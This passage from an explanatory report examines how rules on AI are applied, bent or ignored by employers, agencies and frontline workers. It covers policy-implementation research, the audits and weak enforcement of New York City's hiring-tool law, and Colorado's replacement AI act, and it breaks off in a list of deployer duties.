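# AI rules at the point of use: how employers, hospitals, schools and app developers apply, bend or ignore them

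## How a rule reaches the person who applies it, and what usually happens on the way

Most rules on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) are either laws or contract terms. Legislatures and regulators write the laws, which cover what organisations may do with AI systems. The companies that train the systems write the contract terms, which cover what their customers may do with them. These rule-makers are usually absent when a recruiter decides how far to trust the score beside a job application, or a nurse decides whether to act on an alert. Several organisations stand between the rule-makers and the recruiter or nurse, each with its own budget and lawyers, and each can narrow a rule, delay it or interpret it in its own way.

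Political scientists call the process of putting a rule into practice policy implementation. They have studied it closely since the early 1970s, mostly in programmes that had nothing to do with computers, such as job creation, welfare and policing. Their work gives some grounds for predicting how AI rules will fare, and critics have had time to find its weak points. It doesn't cover decisions that software may now partly make, because in the older cases a person always made the decision.

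### The parties in the chain

A case from child welfare shows who the parties are. Under the Family First Prevention Services Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018, child welfare providers receive federal reimbursement only if they use methods backed by research and show that staff follow those methods faithfully. Providers choose how to show this. *Discretion in Fidelity Practice* (Maschke, 2026) follows a nonprofit in a small rural state as it adopted an AI tool to do this. The tool records sessions with clients and reports on how closely the staff member kept to Motivational Interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out people's own reasons for changing.

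Congress is the lawmaker here. A company that sells a finished tool of this kind is a vendor, and the nonprofit is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The employee who switches the recorder on is a frontline worker, the person who applies a rule to an individual case. The client whose conversation the tool records is at the end of the chain.

A second set of rules can pass down the same chain by contract. Many AI products are built by one company, the app developer, on a model trained by another, the model supplier. The supplier's usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do with the model, and the app developer has to follow it whatever the law requires.

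Maschke spent more than 120 hours observing the nonprofit and interviewed 40 of its staff, 25 of them on the front line. The leaders did not know what data the federal government would want, or by when, and saw the tool as a way to prepare for as many possibilities as they could. Most frontline workers disliked it. They felt it made sessions unsafe for themselves and their clients, and saw it as one more box to tick. So they chose when to use it. Some recorded "chatty" clients, who would give the tool plenty to score. Others recorded only light conversations, to keep painful matters out of the recordings, and some recorded whoever was in front of them when a deadline was near. These are preliminary results from one organisation, but there the reports cover sessions that staff picked for different reasons, and contain little information about their ordinary work.

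The Act is not a rule about AI, and the tool was only a means of obeying it, but rules about AI pass through the same chain of people. Discretion was enough to cause the slippage in this case, without anyone having to break the law. Discretion is the room a rule leaves, on paper or in practice, for the person applying it to choose. Everyone in the chain has some, and a deployer has a great deal under self-scoping, where the regulated organisation itself decides whether a rule covers it. New York City's law on hiring tools works this way, and it led to what researchers call null compliance, where outsiders cannot tell whether an organisation is breaking the rule or is not covered by it.

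A rule may also require a deployer to carry out local evaluation, which means testing a tool on the deployer's own population instead of relying on the vendor's results. It may require human review, in which a person examines the tool's output and has the power to reject it. Under complaint-driven enforcement, an investigation begins only when somebody reports a suspected breach, and a person who never learns that a tool was involved won't know to report one.

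### Chains of approval

*Implementation* (1973), by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, is the best-known account of how a well-funded and popular policy can fail. It examines a US Economic Development Administration project in Oakland, California. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) recounts how the agency meant to create permanent jobs for minority workers by paying for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, which a private company would lease and staff. The project had funding, local leaders seemed to support it, and there was little open conflict, yet several years later almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky wrote that the causes of failure "were of a prosaic and everyday character". Many parties had to give approvals and then stick to what they had agreed.

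They backed the story with arithmetic. If a project needs *n* independent agreements, each with probability *p*, the chance of getting them all is *pⁿ*. The Oakland project needed about 70, so its chance of getting them all was about 49% if each was 99% likely, and about 3% if each was 95% likely. At 95% each, a project has worse than even odds once it needs 14 agreements. An AI rule that passes through five parties has about a 77% chance of getting through all of them at 95% each, and about a 33% chance at 80% each.

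The weak point is the assumption that no agreement affects another. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, describes how an earlier critic, Elinor Bowen, relaxed it, which can change the result a great deal. If a project's promoters can ask each reluctant party a second time, with the same 95% chance of a yes, each agreement comes through 99.75% of the time, and the chance of getting all 70 rises from 3% to about 84%. If they instead bundle the 70 agreements into ten packages, each with a 95% chance, the chance of getting them all rises to about 60%. People also join what others have already joined, so an early yes can make later ones more likely. Alexander added that the probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fits only one special case of implementation.

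Linked decisions can weaken a rule as well as strengthen it. If one law firm advises that a rule does not cover a certain kind of tool, a hundred employers may follow that advice and fail to apply the rule.

So the percentages do not deserve much weight. Hupe (2011), in *The thesis of incongruent implementation*, noted that policymakers still commonly held the view behind them, that more links mean a smaller chance of getting what the policy intended, although researchers had hardly investigated it since Bowen's critique. O'Toole thought that Pressman and Wildavsky had fitted their theory to the story after the fact. The mechanism still seems to hold, with ordinary delays and second thoughts adding up even when no one opposes the policy.

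The problem is also worse for AI rules than it was in Oakland. There, a missing approval stopped the project, and anyone could see that there was no hangar. When a deployer fails to test a tool or to tell people about it, the tool generally keeps running. The organisation therefore loses very little by delaying, and the delay is hard for outsiders to see.

### Workers with too many cases

Pressman and Wildavsky looked mostly at agencies and companies. Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) looks at the people who finally apply a policy, such as the teachers, police officers, judges and welfare workers who deal with the public face to face. Lipsky argued that policy is in important ways made in "the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers".

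The work is too varied to script, so workers need discretion, and writing more rules does not remove it. Welfare regulations were so long and changed so often that staff could apply only the basic ones consistently, and police officers could not arrest everyone they saw committing an offence, so both groups chose which rules to enforce. Heavy caseloads also force workers to make choices. Legal aid lawyers with 80 to 100 clients might be actively working for a dozen. An observer in one court that heard both serious and minor charges found that the judge dealt with 72% of cases in a minute or less. Under such pressure, people sort cases into types, ration their attention and find shortcuts. Managers may not approve of the shortcuts, but they often tolerate them because the work would stop otherwise. Together, thousands of these choices determine what the public actually gets, regardless of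 what was promised in the statute.

Lipsky argued that more money does not necessarily solve the problem, because demand for public services grows to meet supply. He compared them to the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane drew enough new drivers to bring back the traffic jam.

Lipsky's theory applies fairly directly to AI rules that require human review, because somebody has to fit that review into a working day. If a rule adds a careful check to each case and nobody removes other work, the theory implies that the check will shrink to fit whatever time is left, which may be only enough to click "approve".

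Lipsky limited his theory to jobs with scarce resources, vague or conflicting goals, performance that is hard to measure, and clients who mostly cannot go elsewhere. He wrote that lawyers with four or five cases at a time would behave differently. Because he wrote about public employees, extending the theory to a recruiter in a private company is a guess, though a recruiter with a week to read several hundred applications seems to meet most of the conditions. An engineer at an app developer meets fewer of them.

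*Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service*, a later criticism of Lipsky, draws on a qualitative study to argue that he left out the discretion of senior managers, and that their choices help create the confusion and scarcity that frontline workers struggle with. With AI tools, managers plausibly make the largest choices. They decide whether to buy the tool, whether the company's lawyers should treat it as falling under a given law, and how many minutes a reviewer gets per case. These decisions settle much of how a rule is applied before the frontline worker has a say.

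### Ambiguity and conflict

Researchers who studied policy from the lawmaker down and those who studied it from the frontline worker up disagreed for much of the 1980s about which of the two mattered. In 1995 the political scientist Richard Matland proposed that each side was right about some policies, depending on how ambiguous a policy's goals and methods are and how much the parties' interests conflict over it. He used these two features to distinguish four kinds of implementation.

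| Kind | Ambiguity | Conflict | What mainly decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Resources |
| Political | Low | High | Power |
| Experimental | High | Low | Local conditions: who takes part and what they know |
| Symbolic | High | High | The strength of local coalitions |

A duty to post a notice in fixed wording is close to the administrative kind, and a deployer with the staff and the money will probably post it. If the wording is just as clear but an industry strongly opposes the rule, implementation becomes political, and the industry complies only where an enforcer can compel it. Few people oppose guidance that teachers should use AI "responsibly", but the word has no settled meaning, so every school will probably do something different. A duty to prevent "unfair" results from a profitable tool would be symbolic, which is the hardest kind to carry out.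 Zahariadis and Exadaktylos (2016), in a passage that *Political Implementation* reproduces, summarise Matland's point that local coalitions shape the outcome when ambiguity and conflict are both high.

Matland himself saw a complication in the scheme. Lawmakers who cannot settle a conflict often write a vague sentence that both sides can vote for, which passes the conflict down the chain to people with less authority to resolve it. A vague rule that seemed uncontroversial when it passed may therefore turn out to be symbolic once somebody tries to apply it.

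### Compliance on paper, and blame

In *Working law*, the sociologist Edelman studied how American companies responded to the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination at work in broad terms. Almost all of them now have antidiscrimination policies, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior posts, and tend to earn less. Edelman's explanation starts with the law's broad wording, which leaves open what counts as compliance. Managers therefore play a large part in deciding, and they settle on things an organisation can easily produce, such as a written policy or a grievance procedure.

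A review of *Working Law* describes how judges who see these procedures in case after case gradually defer to them, until having the procedure counts as obeying the law. By then the regulated organisations have supplied much of the law's meaning themselves, a process Edelman calls legal endogeneity. The equivalent for AI rules is paper compliance, which means having the required policy, notice or audit without the change in practice it was meant to bring. On Edelman's account, inspectors and courts may come to accept the paperwork as real compliance, a wider danger than a few companies fooling an inspector.

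Inequality persists even though policies are everywhere, but this does not show that the policies did nothing, since nobody can observe the same companies without them. Edelman grants that they represent some progress. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. Even a policy that exists only on paper at first can give an employee something to cite in a complaint, or a conscientious manager a reason to ask for a budget.

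Paperwork can also protect people from blame after something goes wrong. In a 1986 article, the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2011), extended the idea to officials and organisations and sorted their methods into three groups. The first is presentation, such as making excuses and timing announcements well. The second is delegating or contracting out a risky task so that another body will be held responsible. The third is following a protocol to the letter, even a bad one, because staff don't get fired for doing so.

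A chain of vendors and deployers makes it easy to shift blame for a failure. The deployer can say that it bought a tested product, the vendor can reply that the customer used it in a way the manual warned against, and both can point to the employee who signed off on the result. Human review may therefore supply a person to blame whether or not it catches many errors, and experimenters have since tested how many it catches. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2026) lists responsibility split among several actors as one of the risks of AI in city government. Shifting blame should be harder where a statute or contract names in advance who answers for what. Weaver and Hood wrote mainly about politics and government, where such clauses are rarer than they are between companies.

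### When bending a rule repairs it

Departing from a rule can also do good, and one of the best examples is in Lipsky's own book. Hospitals of the US Veterans Administration were not allowed to treat outpatients, partly because Congress did not want them to compete with private doctors. An exception allowed tests and other care for patients whom the hospital expected to admit. Doctors used it freely for people who needed treatment but not a bed, and few patients on the list of expected admissions ever entered the hospital. When the administration later permitted outpatient care, one hospital's new programme took in 148 patients in its first five months, while the old list fell from 122 to 73. Fifty-one patients moved directly from the list to the programme, which suggests that doctors had already been using the list to provide outpatient care.

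Many people would say the doctors were right and the rule was wrong. Goldsmith and Yang, reviewing later research, argue more generally that rigid policies such as mandatory arrest give predictable results even when those results do harm, and that workers with too little discretion can become less willing to carry out a policy at all. In Maschke's study, too, the workers who kept painful conversations away from the recorder were protecting their clients.

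But discretion does not always work in the client's favour. Lipsky also describes Boston judges who sent defendants to pretrial programmes of counselling and job training in numbers the programmes could not handle, sometimes ignoring the entry requirements. The programmes spared judges the unpleasant choice between jailing someone and letting them go. Discretion that helps clients can also mislead. The Veterans Administration's records showed planned admissions where there were none, so anyone relying on them would have thought the rule was working. A departure from an AI rule is therefore weak evidence of failure on its own. It matters whom the departure serves and whether the people who could change the rule hear of it.

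### Algorithms in the same position

If discretion lets people repair a rule, moving the decision into software might remove the repairs along with the abuses. *Street-Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) applies Lipsky's theory to systems that make decisions about people directly, such as those that moderate videos, grade online piecework or recommend bail. These systems also have to fill the gap between a general policy and an unforeseen case. Alkhatib and Bernstein argue that the systems fill it badly because a police officer or judge can notice that a case is strange and rethink what the rule is for before deciding, while a trained classifier applies the boundary it learned from past data. Its designers can move the boundary only afterwards, usually because somebody complained.

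Alkhatib and Bernstein's clearest example is YouTube, whose software classed videos with the word "transgender" in the title as sexual and withheld their advertising income. Some creators deleted the word, changed nothing else, and got their income back. The same software let through cartoons in which children's characters were tortured. Alkhatib and Bernstein argue that more training data would not have fixed this, because the meanings of words change and the system always works from past examples. Bail decisions raise a similar problem when a defendant has a rare combination of traits, because ten times the data might add only one more person like them.

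They do not claim that people are fair. Officials have used discretion to discriminate for as long as they have had it. The proposed remedies also come from bureaucracy: appeals to a person or model that had no part in the first decision, compensation for lost income, and showing people the past cases the system rated most similar to theirs, so they can explain how their own case differs.

It is unclear how much of this holds for newer systems. Alkhatib and Bernstein assumed that a system needs feedback or retraining before it can adjust, and said the situation might improve if that changed. A language model can read a written policy and reason about an odd case before it answers, which a 2019 classifier could not, so the timing objection looks weaker than it did. Goldsmith and Yang suggest that working back and forth with such a model may make officials' own judgement more reflective, although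 their paper is mainly conceptual. Another worry remains: when a widely used model misreads a rule, the mistake affects everyone's cases, not just those of one frontline worker.

Most AI rules apply to a person working with a tool. Alkhatib and Bernstein concede that Lipsky's work offers little on what happens when the two conflict. They cite research in which court staff kept their autonomy by stalling over algorithmic recommendations, gaming them or openly criticising them. Goldsmith and Yang think that AI shifts discretion among managers, frontline staff and citizens more than it removes it. If they are right, someone still bends the rule, but it may be the person who configures the software.

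### Five predictions

Together, these studies suggest five things to expect of AI rules. None follows strictly from the theory, and each could turn out to be false.

1. Organisations allowed to self-scope mostly find themselves outside the rule. Deciding that a rule does not apply is cheaper than obeying it, and managers have the discretion to decide. The prediction fails if most organisations that plausibly fall under such a rule declare that they do.

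2. Compliance follows resources. Testing a tool takes money and skilled staff, so large and wealthy deployers should do more of it than small ones under the same rule, even where the small ones are just as willing. Equal rates of compliance among rich and poor organisations would count against this.

3. Documents appear before practice changes. Edelman's companies wrote policies first, and a policy is quicker to produce than a new way of working. The telling evidence is a measure of what staff do, taken separately from what the organisation has published.

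4. Hurried workers take shortcuts the rule forbids. If Lipsky is right, the shortcuts should grow with the caseload and shrink when workers get more time. If they are just as common among people with time to spare, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in training or in plain disagreement with the rule.

5. After harm, each party points to the next. The vendor, the deployer and the frontline worker each have a reason to do so and usually some paper to support it. A party that accepts responsibility before a court or a contract compels it to would be evidence against the prediction.

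## New York City's hiring-tool law: employers decide whether it covers them

New York City's Local Law 144, which the City Council enacted in 2021, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency responsible for it, issued two rounds of draft rules and postponed enforcement twice before starting on July 5, 2023. Although the law is short and its duties are concrete, checking who obeys it has been very hard, mainly because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software.

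### What an employer has to do

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool". Roughly, this is software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank or sort applicants for a job or promotion, and that substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement about them. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains what an employer must do before using one.

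Before an employer uses the tool, an independent auditor must calculate how it treats applicants of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer can rely on that audit for one year. It must post a summary of the results in the employment section of its website, along with the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The employer can give this notice by letter or email, in the job advertisement, or in a general statement on its website that mentions no particular job.

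Early screening counts as an employment decision, so leaving the final choice to a manager does not exempt an employer from the law. The law does not cover searching a bank of résumés for people to invite, because those people have not applied.

All these duties fall on employers and employment agencies, not on the vendor that built the tool, although the vendor may arrange the audit for its customers. A city can regulate employers within its borders but has little power over a software company based elsewhere. The employer is therefore responsible for testing a system that someone else trained and maintains.

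The law lets an employer keep using a tool however large a gap between groups the audit shows, as long as the employer publishes the gap. The ordinary laws against discrimination still apply, and other agencies enforce them. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the notice to applicants must explain how to request another selection process, if one is available, but the employer need not offer one. An applicant who objects to the tool may be able to avoid it only by not applying. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this protection when it describes a right to "opt out" of the tool.

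Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Applicants cannot sue under the law, so enforcement depends on the agency, which has mostly waited for complaints.

### Two employers, one tool

The phrase "substantially assist or replace" determines who has these duties. Under DCWP's rule, a tool meets the definition if the employer does any one of the following:

1. relies on the tool's output alone and considers nothing else;
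2. uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
3. uses the output to overrule a conclusion that came from other factors, including a person's judgement.

All three describe how the employer uses the output, so the law can cover the same software at one company but not at another. Suppose two employers license the same résumé-scoring tool and combine its score with a recruiter's rating and a written test.

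| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the tool's score | 40% | One third |
| Weight of the recruiter's rating | 30% | One third |
| Weight of the written test | 30% | One third |
| Must audit, publish and notify? | Yes | No |

Employer B has none of the duties as long as it never lets the score overrule the recruiter, because a criterion weighted equally with the others does not outweigh them. The tool's score may still decide many of B's cases. If most applicants get similar marks from the recruiter and on the test, the score is the main difference between them, and a low one is enough to get an applicant rejected.

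Few recruiters work from exact percentages. A company's written procedure may describe the score as one factor among several, while a recruiter with 400 applications and one afternoon opens only those at the top of the ranking. Under the rule's wording, that employer is relying on the tool and has all the duties. But the company's lawyers will probably decide whether the law applies by reading the written procedure, and outsiders see neither the procedure nor how the recruiter works. Lipsky's argument about caseloads implies that a heavier workload makes recruiters more likely to use the tool in a way the law covers, while making it less likely that anyone records this use.

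DCWP changed its first draft of the definition after comments from employers, vendors and advocacy groups, to give it "greater focus". Groves and colleagues analysed the public comments and concluded that industry lobbying had shaped the revised definition, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). Colorado and California have since tried their own definitions.

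### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main number in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool favours each group. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides the number selected in a group by the number who applied, which gives the group's selection rate. Then:

*impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group*

Gerchick and colleagues illustrate this with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. The tool advances 50 men and 40 women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The men's impact ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, and the women's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

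In American employment law, 0.8 is the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a guideline that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has used. Under the rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. The women in the example are exactly at this threshold. If the tool had advanced 39 of them, their ratio would have been 0.78, which is below it. The EEOC has called the guideline "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio can have a lawful explanation, such as a genuine requirement of the job, and a high one does not prove that a tool is fair. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the numbers that the four-fifths rule uses, but does not mention the rule.

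Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. This "scoring rate" replaces the selection rate in the formula. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. For example, suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 16 of them are men, the actual selection rates are 0.16 for men and 0.04 for women, a ratio of 0.25.

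DCWP's rule includes a worked example of a tool that scores people for "culture fit". Women as a whole have an impact ratio of 0.82, but white applicants have 0.58 and Asian women 0.33. The figures are only illustrative, but a real employer with the same results would have met its obligations under this law by posting them. The example also shows that a ratio can be based on very few people. It includes 12 Asian women, three of whom (25%) scored above the median.

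### What 155 students could find

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) tested how much of this a job seeker would see. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers for an audit or a notice. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Most of the employers came from a list of organisations that had hired recent Cornell graduates.

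The search found audits from 18 of the 391 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). Some of the employers had no openings in New York at the time, but the rates were only slightly higher among the 267 that did, with 14 audits and 12 notices. Only 11 employers had published both documents.

Wright and colleagues could not find the documents on 95% of employers' websites, but they could not tell which of these employers were breaking the law. They call the situation null compliance and list seven possible explanations. An employer would be within the law if it uses no such tool, has correctly judged that its tool falls outside the definition, or sends its notices by email, which the law allows. It would be in breach if it has never heard of the law, is using the tool while still looking for an auditor, or has an audit that it prefers not to publish. The documents may also be on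 a page so obscure that nobody finds them.

Null compliance means the public cannot tell whether an employer is obeying the law or breaking it. The students' count therefore shows only how many employers visibly complied. Calculating a violation rate would require knowing how many of the 391 used a tool that met the law's definition, and the law does not require anyone to disclose that.

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that completed a survey, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them. This fits the prediction about self-scoping but does not establish it, because few employers answered and some of the 23 may really have had no such tool. A proper test would also require knowing how many employers the law plausibly covers.

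One employer posted an audit under a long disclaimer that its tool did not meet the law's definition. Several posted statements that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools, implying that the law did not cover them, but this rules out only the first of DCWP's three tests.

The study probably undercounts notices and audits. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants, and the survey turned up two audits that they had missed. The sample also leans towards professional jobs. But any audit the students missed would probably be hard for job seekers to find too. Students who found no audit had clicked through 19 pages on average, and most job seekers will give up sooner than a trained student working for course credit.

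### Why silence can be the cheaper choice

An employer that publishes an audit pays the auditor's fee and also takes on legal risk. The summary contains figures that a lawyer would want for a discrimination claim, and no federal body has promised to protect employers from liability over what they disclose. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case can cost much more than the theoretical maximum fine for not publishing, which is $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day for 365 days).

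The comparison has two weaknesses. The maximum fine assumes one violation a day, but the law does not specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job posting, so the actual maximum could be many times higher. And the case cited for the cost of discrimination, a 2023 settlement between the EEOC and iTutorGroup, came to $365,000, which is less than the maximum fine.

Their argument still holds, because an employer has to weigh the fine by the chance of paying it. At a 2% chance, a fine of $547,500 is an expected cost of about $11,000 a year. Even 2% may be too high, since Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote in 2025. But any rejected applicant's lawyer can read a published ratio of 0.6 from the day it is posted.

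Some evidence suggests that employers reason this way. In interviews for a companion study by Groves and colleagues, several auditing firms described clients who had paid for an audit of a tool that met the definition and then declined to post the results. Auditors also said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, yet nearly all the published ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas but removed it before the study began. The employer did not reply when the researchers asked about the removal, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York. This pattern is consistent with employers hiding bad results, but it doesn't prove that they do.

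Lack of money is a less likely explanation. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, while an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. Not all of that software scores people, so the gap between the two figures overstates how many audits are missing. But these companies can afford an audit, so the general expectation that companies with more resources comply more does not explain much here.

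At least one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs in order to comply, though it still used them elsewhere. The researchers think the law is most likely to do good in this way, by making employers ask what their tools do and whether they need them. Whether applicants benefit depends on how biased the human reviewers are, and no employer has to publish an audit of its human reviewers.

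### Inside the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, with 116 audits in total, counting each tool and type of job separately.

In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

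This is compatible with the earlier finding that nearly all published ratios were above 0.8, because each audit can contain many ratios. A full audit of the kind in DCWP's examples has 23: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If each ratio had an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of all audits would contain at least one below that level. Many of the combined groups are also small, so their ratios vary widely by chance. The same audit could therefore support both a company's claim that 22 of its 23 ratios pass and a critic's claim that it shows evidence of adverse impact.

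A larger problem is that auditors often do not know applicants' race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than not. DCWP does not let auditors infer the missing details, so they leave these applicants out of the calculation, and the published summary only has to include the number left out.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far the missing people could move the results. They took the number of applicants whose group was unknown, *x*, and supposed that all of them belonged to one group. That group's true selection rate must then lie between two extremes, depending on whether the tool rejected all of the missing people or selected all of them:

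*selected ÷ (applicants + x)* and *(selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)*

If 20 applicants who did not state their sex are added to the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, the published impact ratio for women is still 0.8. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's true selection rate is 40 ÷ 120, or 0.33, and their impact ratio is 0.67, a clear warning sign. If all 20 were women and all advanced, the rate is 60 ÷ 120, or 0.5, and the ratio is 1, meaning women and men advanced at the same rate.

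The published figure can be almost meaningless for small groups. In the second worked example in DCWP's rule, a résumé screener, 41 Native American applicants have a ratio of 0.85, and another 250 applicants are of unknown sex or race. If all 250 belonged to this group, its ratio could be anything from 0.12 to 1.78.

The method shows that 70% of the impact ratios in the real audits could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. The share fell to 28% when they assumed instead that the missing applicants divide among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. Both figures show what the missing data leave possible, not how many tools actually fall below 0.8.

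An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, such as the 41 Native American applicants in DCWP's example, who make up about 1.6%. In the audits that Wright and colleagues examined, a fifth of the impact ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. The exemption makes statistical sense, because a ratio based on a handful of people is mostly noise, but it means employers are least often required to report on their smallest groups of applicants.

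Even when an audit's figures are complete, they may describe other employers' applicants. An employer may rely on an audit that pools records from many users of the same tool, provided it contributes its own records or has never used the tool before. DCWP sets no minimum contribution, and the pooled records need not come from the same type of job. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and Gerchick and colleagues found that the results appeared to be the same. Pooling may well explain this, and it would be legal. If so, someone applying to JetBlue can't tell from the audit how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants.

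Auditors may use test data when there are too few real records, and DCWP requires only an explanation of where the data came from. About 16% of the reports used test data. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, and in other test data every group had the same selection rate. Random numbers contain no information about how a tool scores anyone, but the employer still has an audit to post and so complies on paper. In its publicity, one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

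It is also unclear how many employers kept publishing audits. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report for 2024. The other employers may have let the yearly audit lapse, stopped using the tool or moved the document, and null compliance makes it impossible to tell which. Some employers posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results were lost unless someone had saved a copy.

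### What the state's auditors found

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, called DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post, reports that staff made 12 calls, three of which got through, and that there were only two real complaints in two years. The test was too small to give a precise failure rate, but it showed that the complaint route was unreliable.

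Better phone routing would probably not have produced many more complaints, because DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which applicants who received no notice can rarely know.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. DCWP's staff had not followed the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under this law and stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same figures.

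The agency drew the 32 companies from lists, compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had already published audits. It did not examine employers that had posted nothing, which gives employers one more reason not to publish.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely attempts it. The staff's reading seems more likely, because DCWP picked the 32 companies from published research rather than complaints, and it defended its reliance on complaints by citing limited resources, not a lack of authority.

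In its reply, DCWP said it did not believe there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. That may be true, but under null compliance such evidence would be lacking whether or not most employers were breaking the law. The agency accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better record-keeping, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, set up a process for finding unreported breaches, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had identified. Most of what it promised will therefore improve how it handles the few complaints it receives.

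### Enforcement in 2026

The rule had not changed by the summer of 2026. In July, DCWP's official page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still listed the version in effect since July 5, 2023. In late August, the agency's main page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, listed no amendment or enforcement case and still had a note that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. The agency may have acted without announcing it there, so the page is only weak evidence that it took no action.

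The agency that enforces the rule has changed more. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner at the start of 2026. In October, the New York labour newspaper The Chief reported in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* that Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws. *Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division at the agency. These would weaken its old defence that it lacked the resources to look for breaches itself. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools now. The inventory would stay inside the company, but an investigator could ask for it.

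## Colorado and California: redefining when a tool has been used and who answers for it

New York City's law covers a hiring tool only if the employer gives its output enough weight, and usually only the employer knows how much it gives. Colorado and California have written different tests, which apply from January 1, 2027 and cover housing, lending and education as well as hiring. Colorado has also partly settled what a vendor owes when its tool discriminates, which New York's law does not address.

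### A law repealed before it applied

Colorado's 2024 AI Act (SB 24-205) was meant to stop "high-risk" AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. It never took effect. StateScoop reports that technology companies criticised its cost and likely effect on innovation, and that legislators moved its start from February to June 2026 in a special session in August 2025. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act, arguing that it violated the First Amendment by making developers build the state's views into their systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

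The replacement drops the most demanding duties. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* lists mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a general duty of reasonable care among the omissions. A deployer must still do four things:

- give notice, which can be a prominent public posting, before it uses a covered tool;
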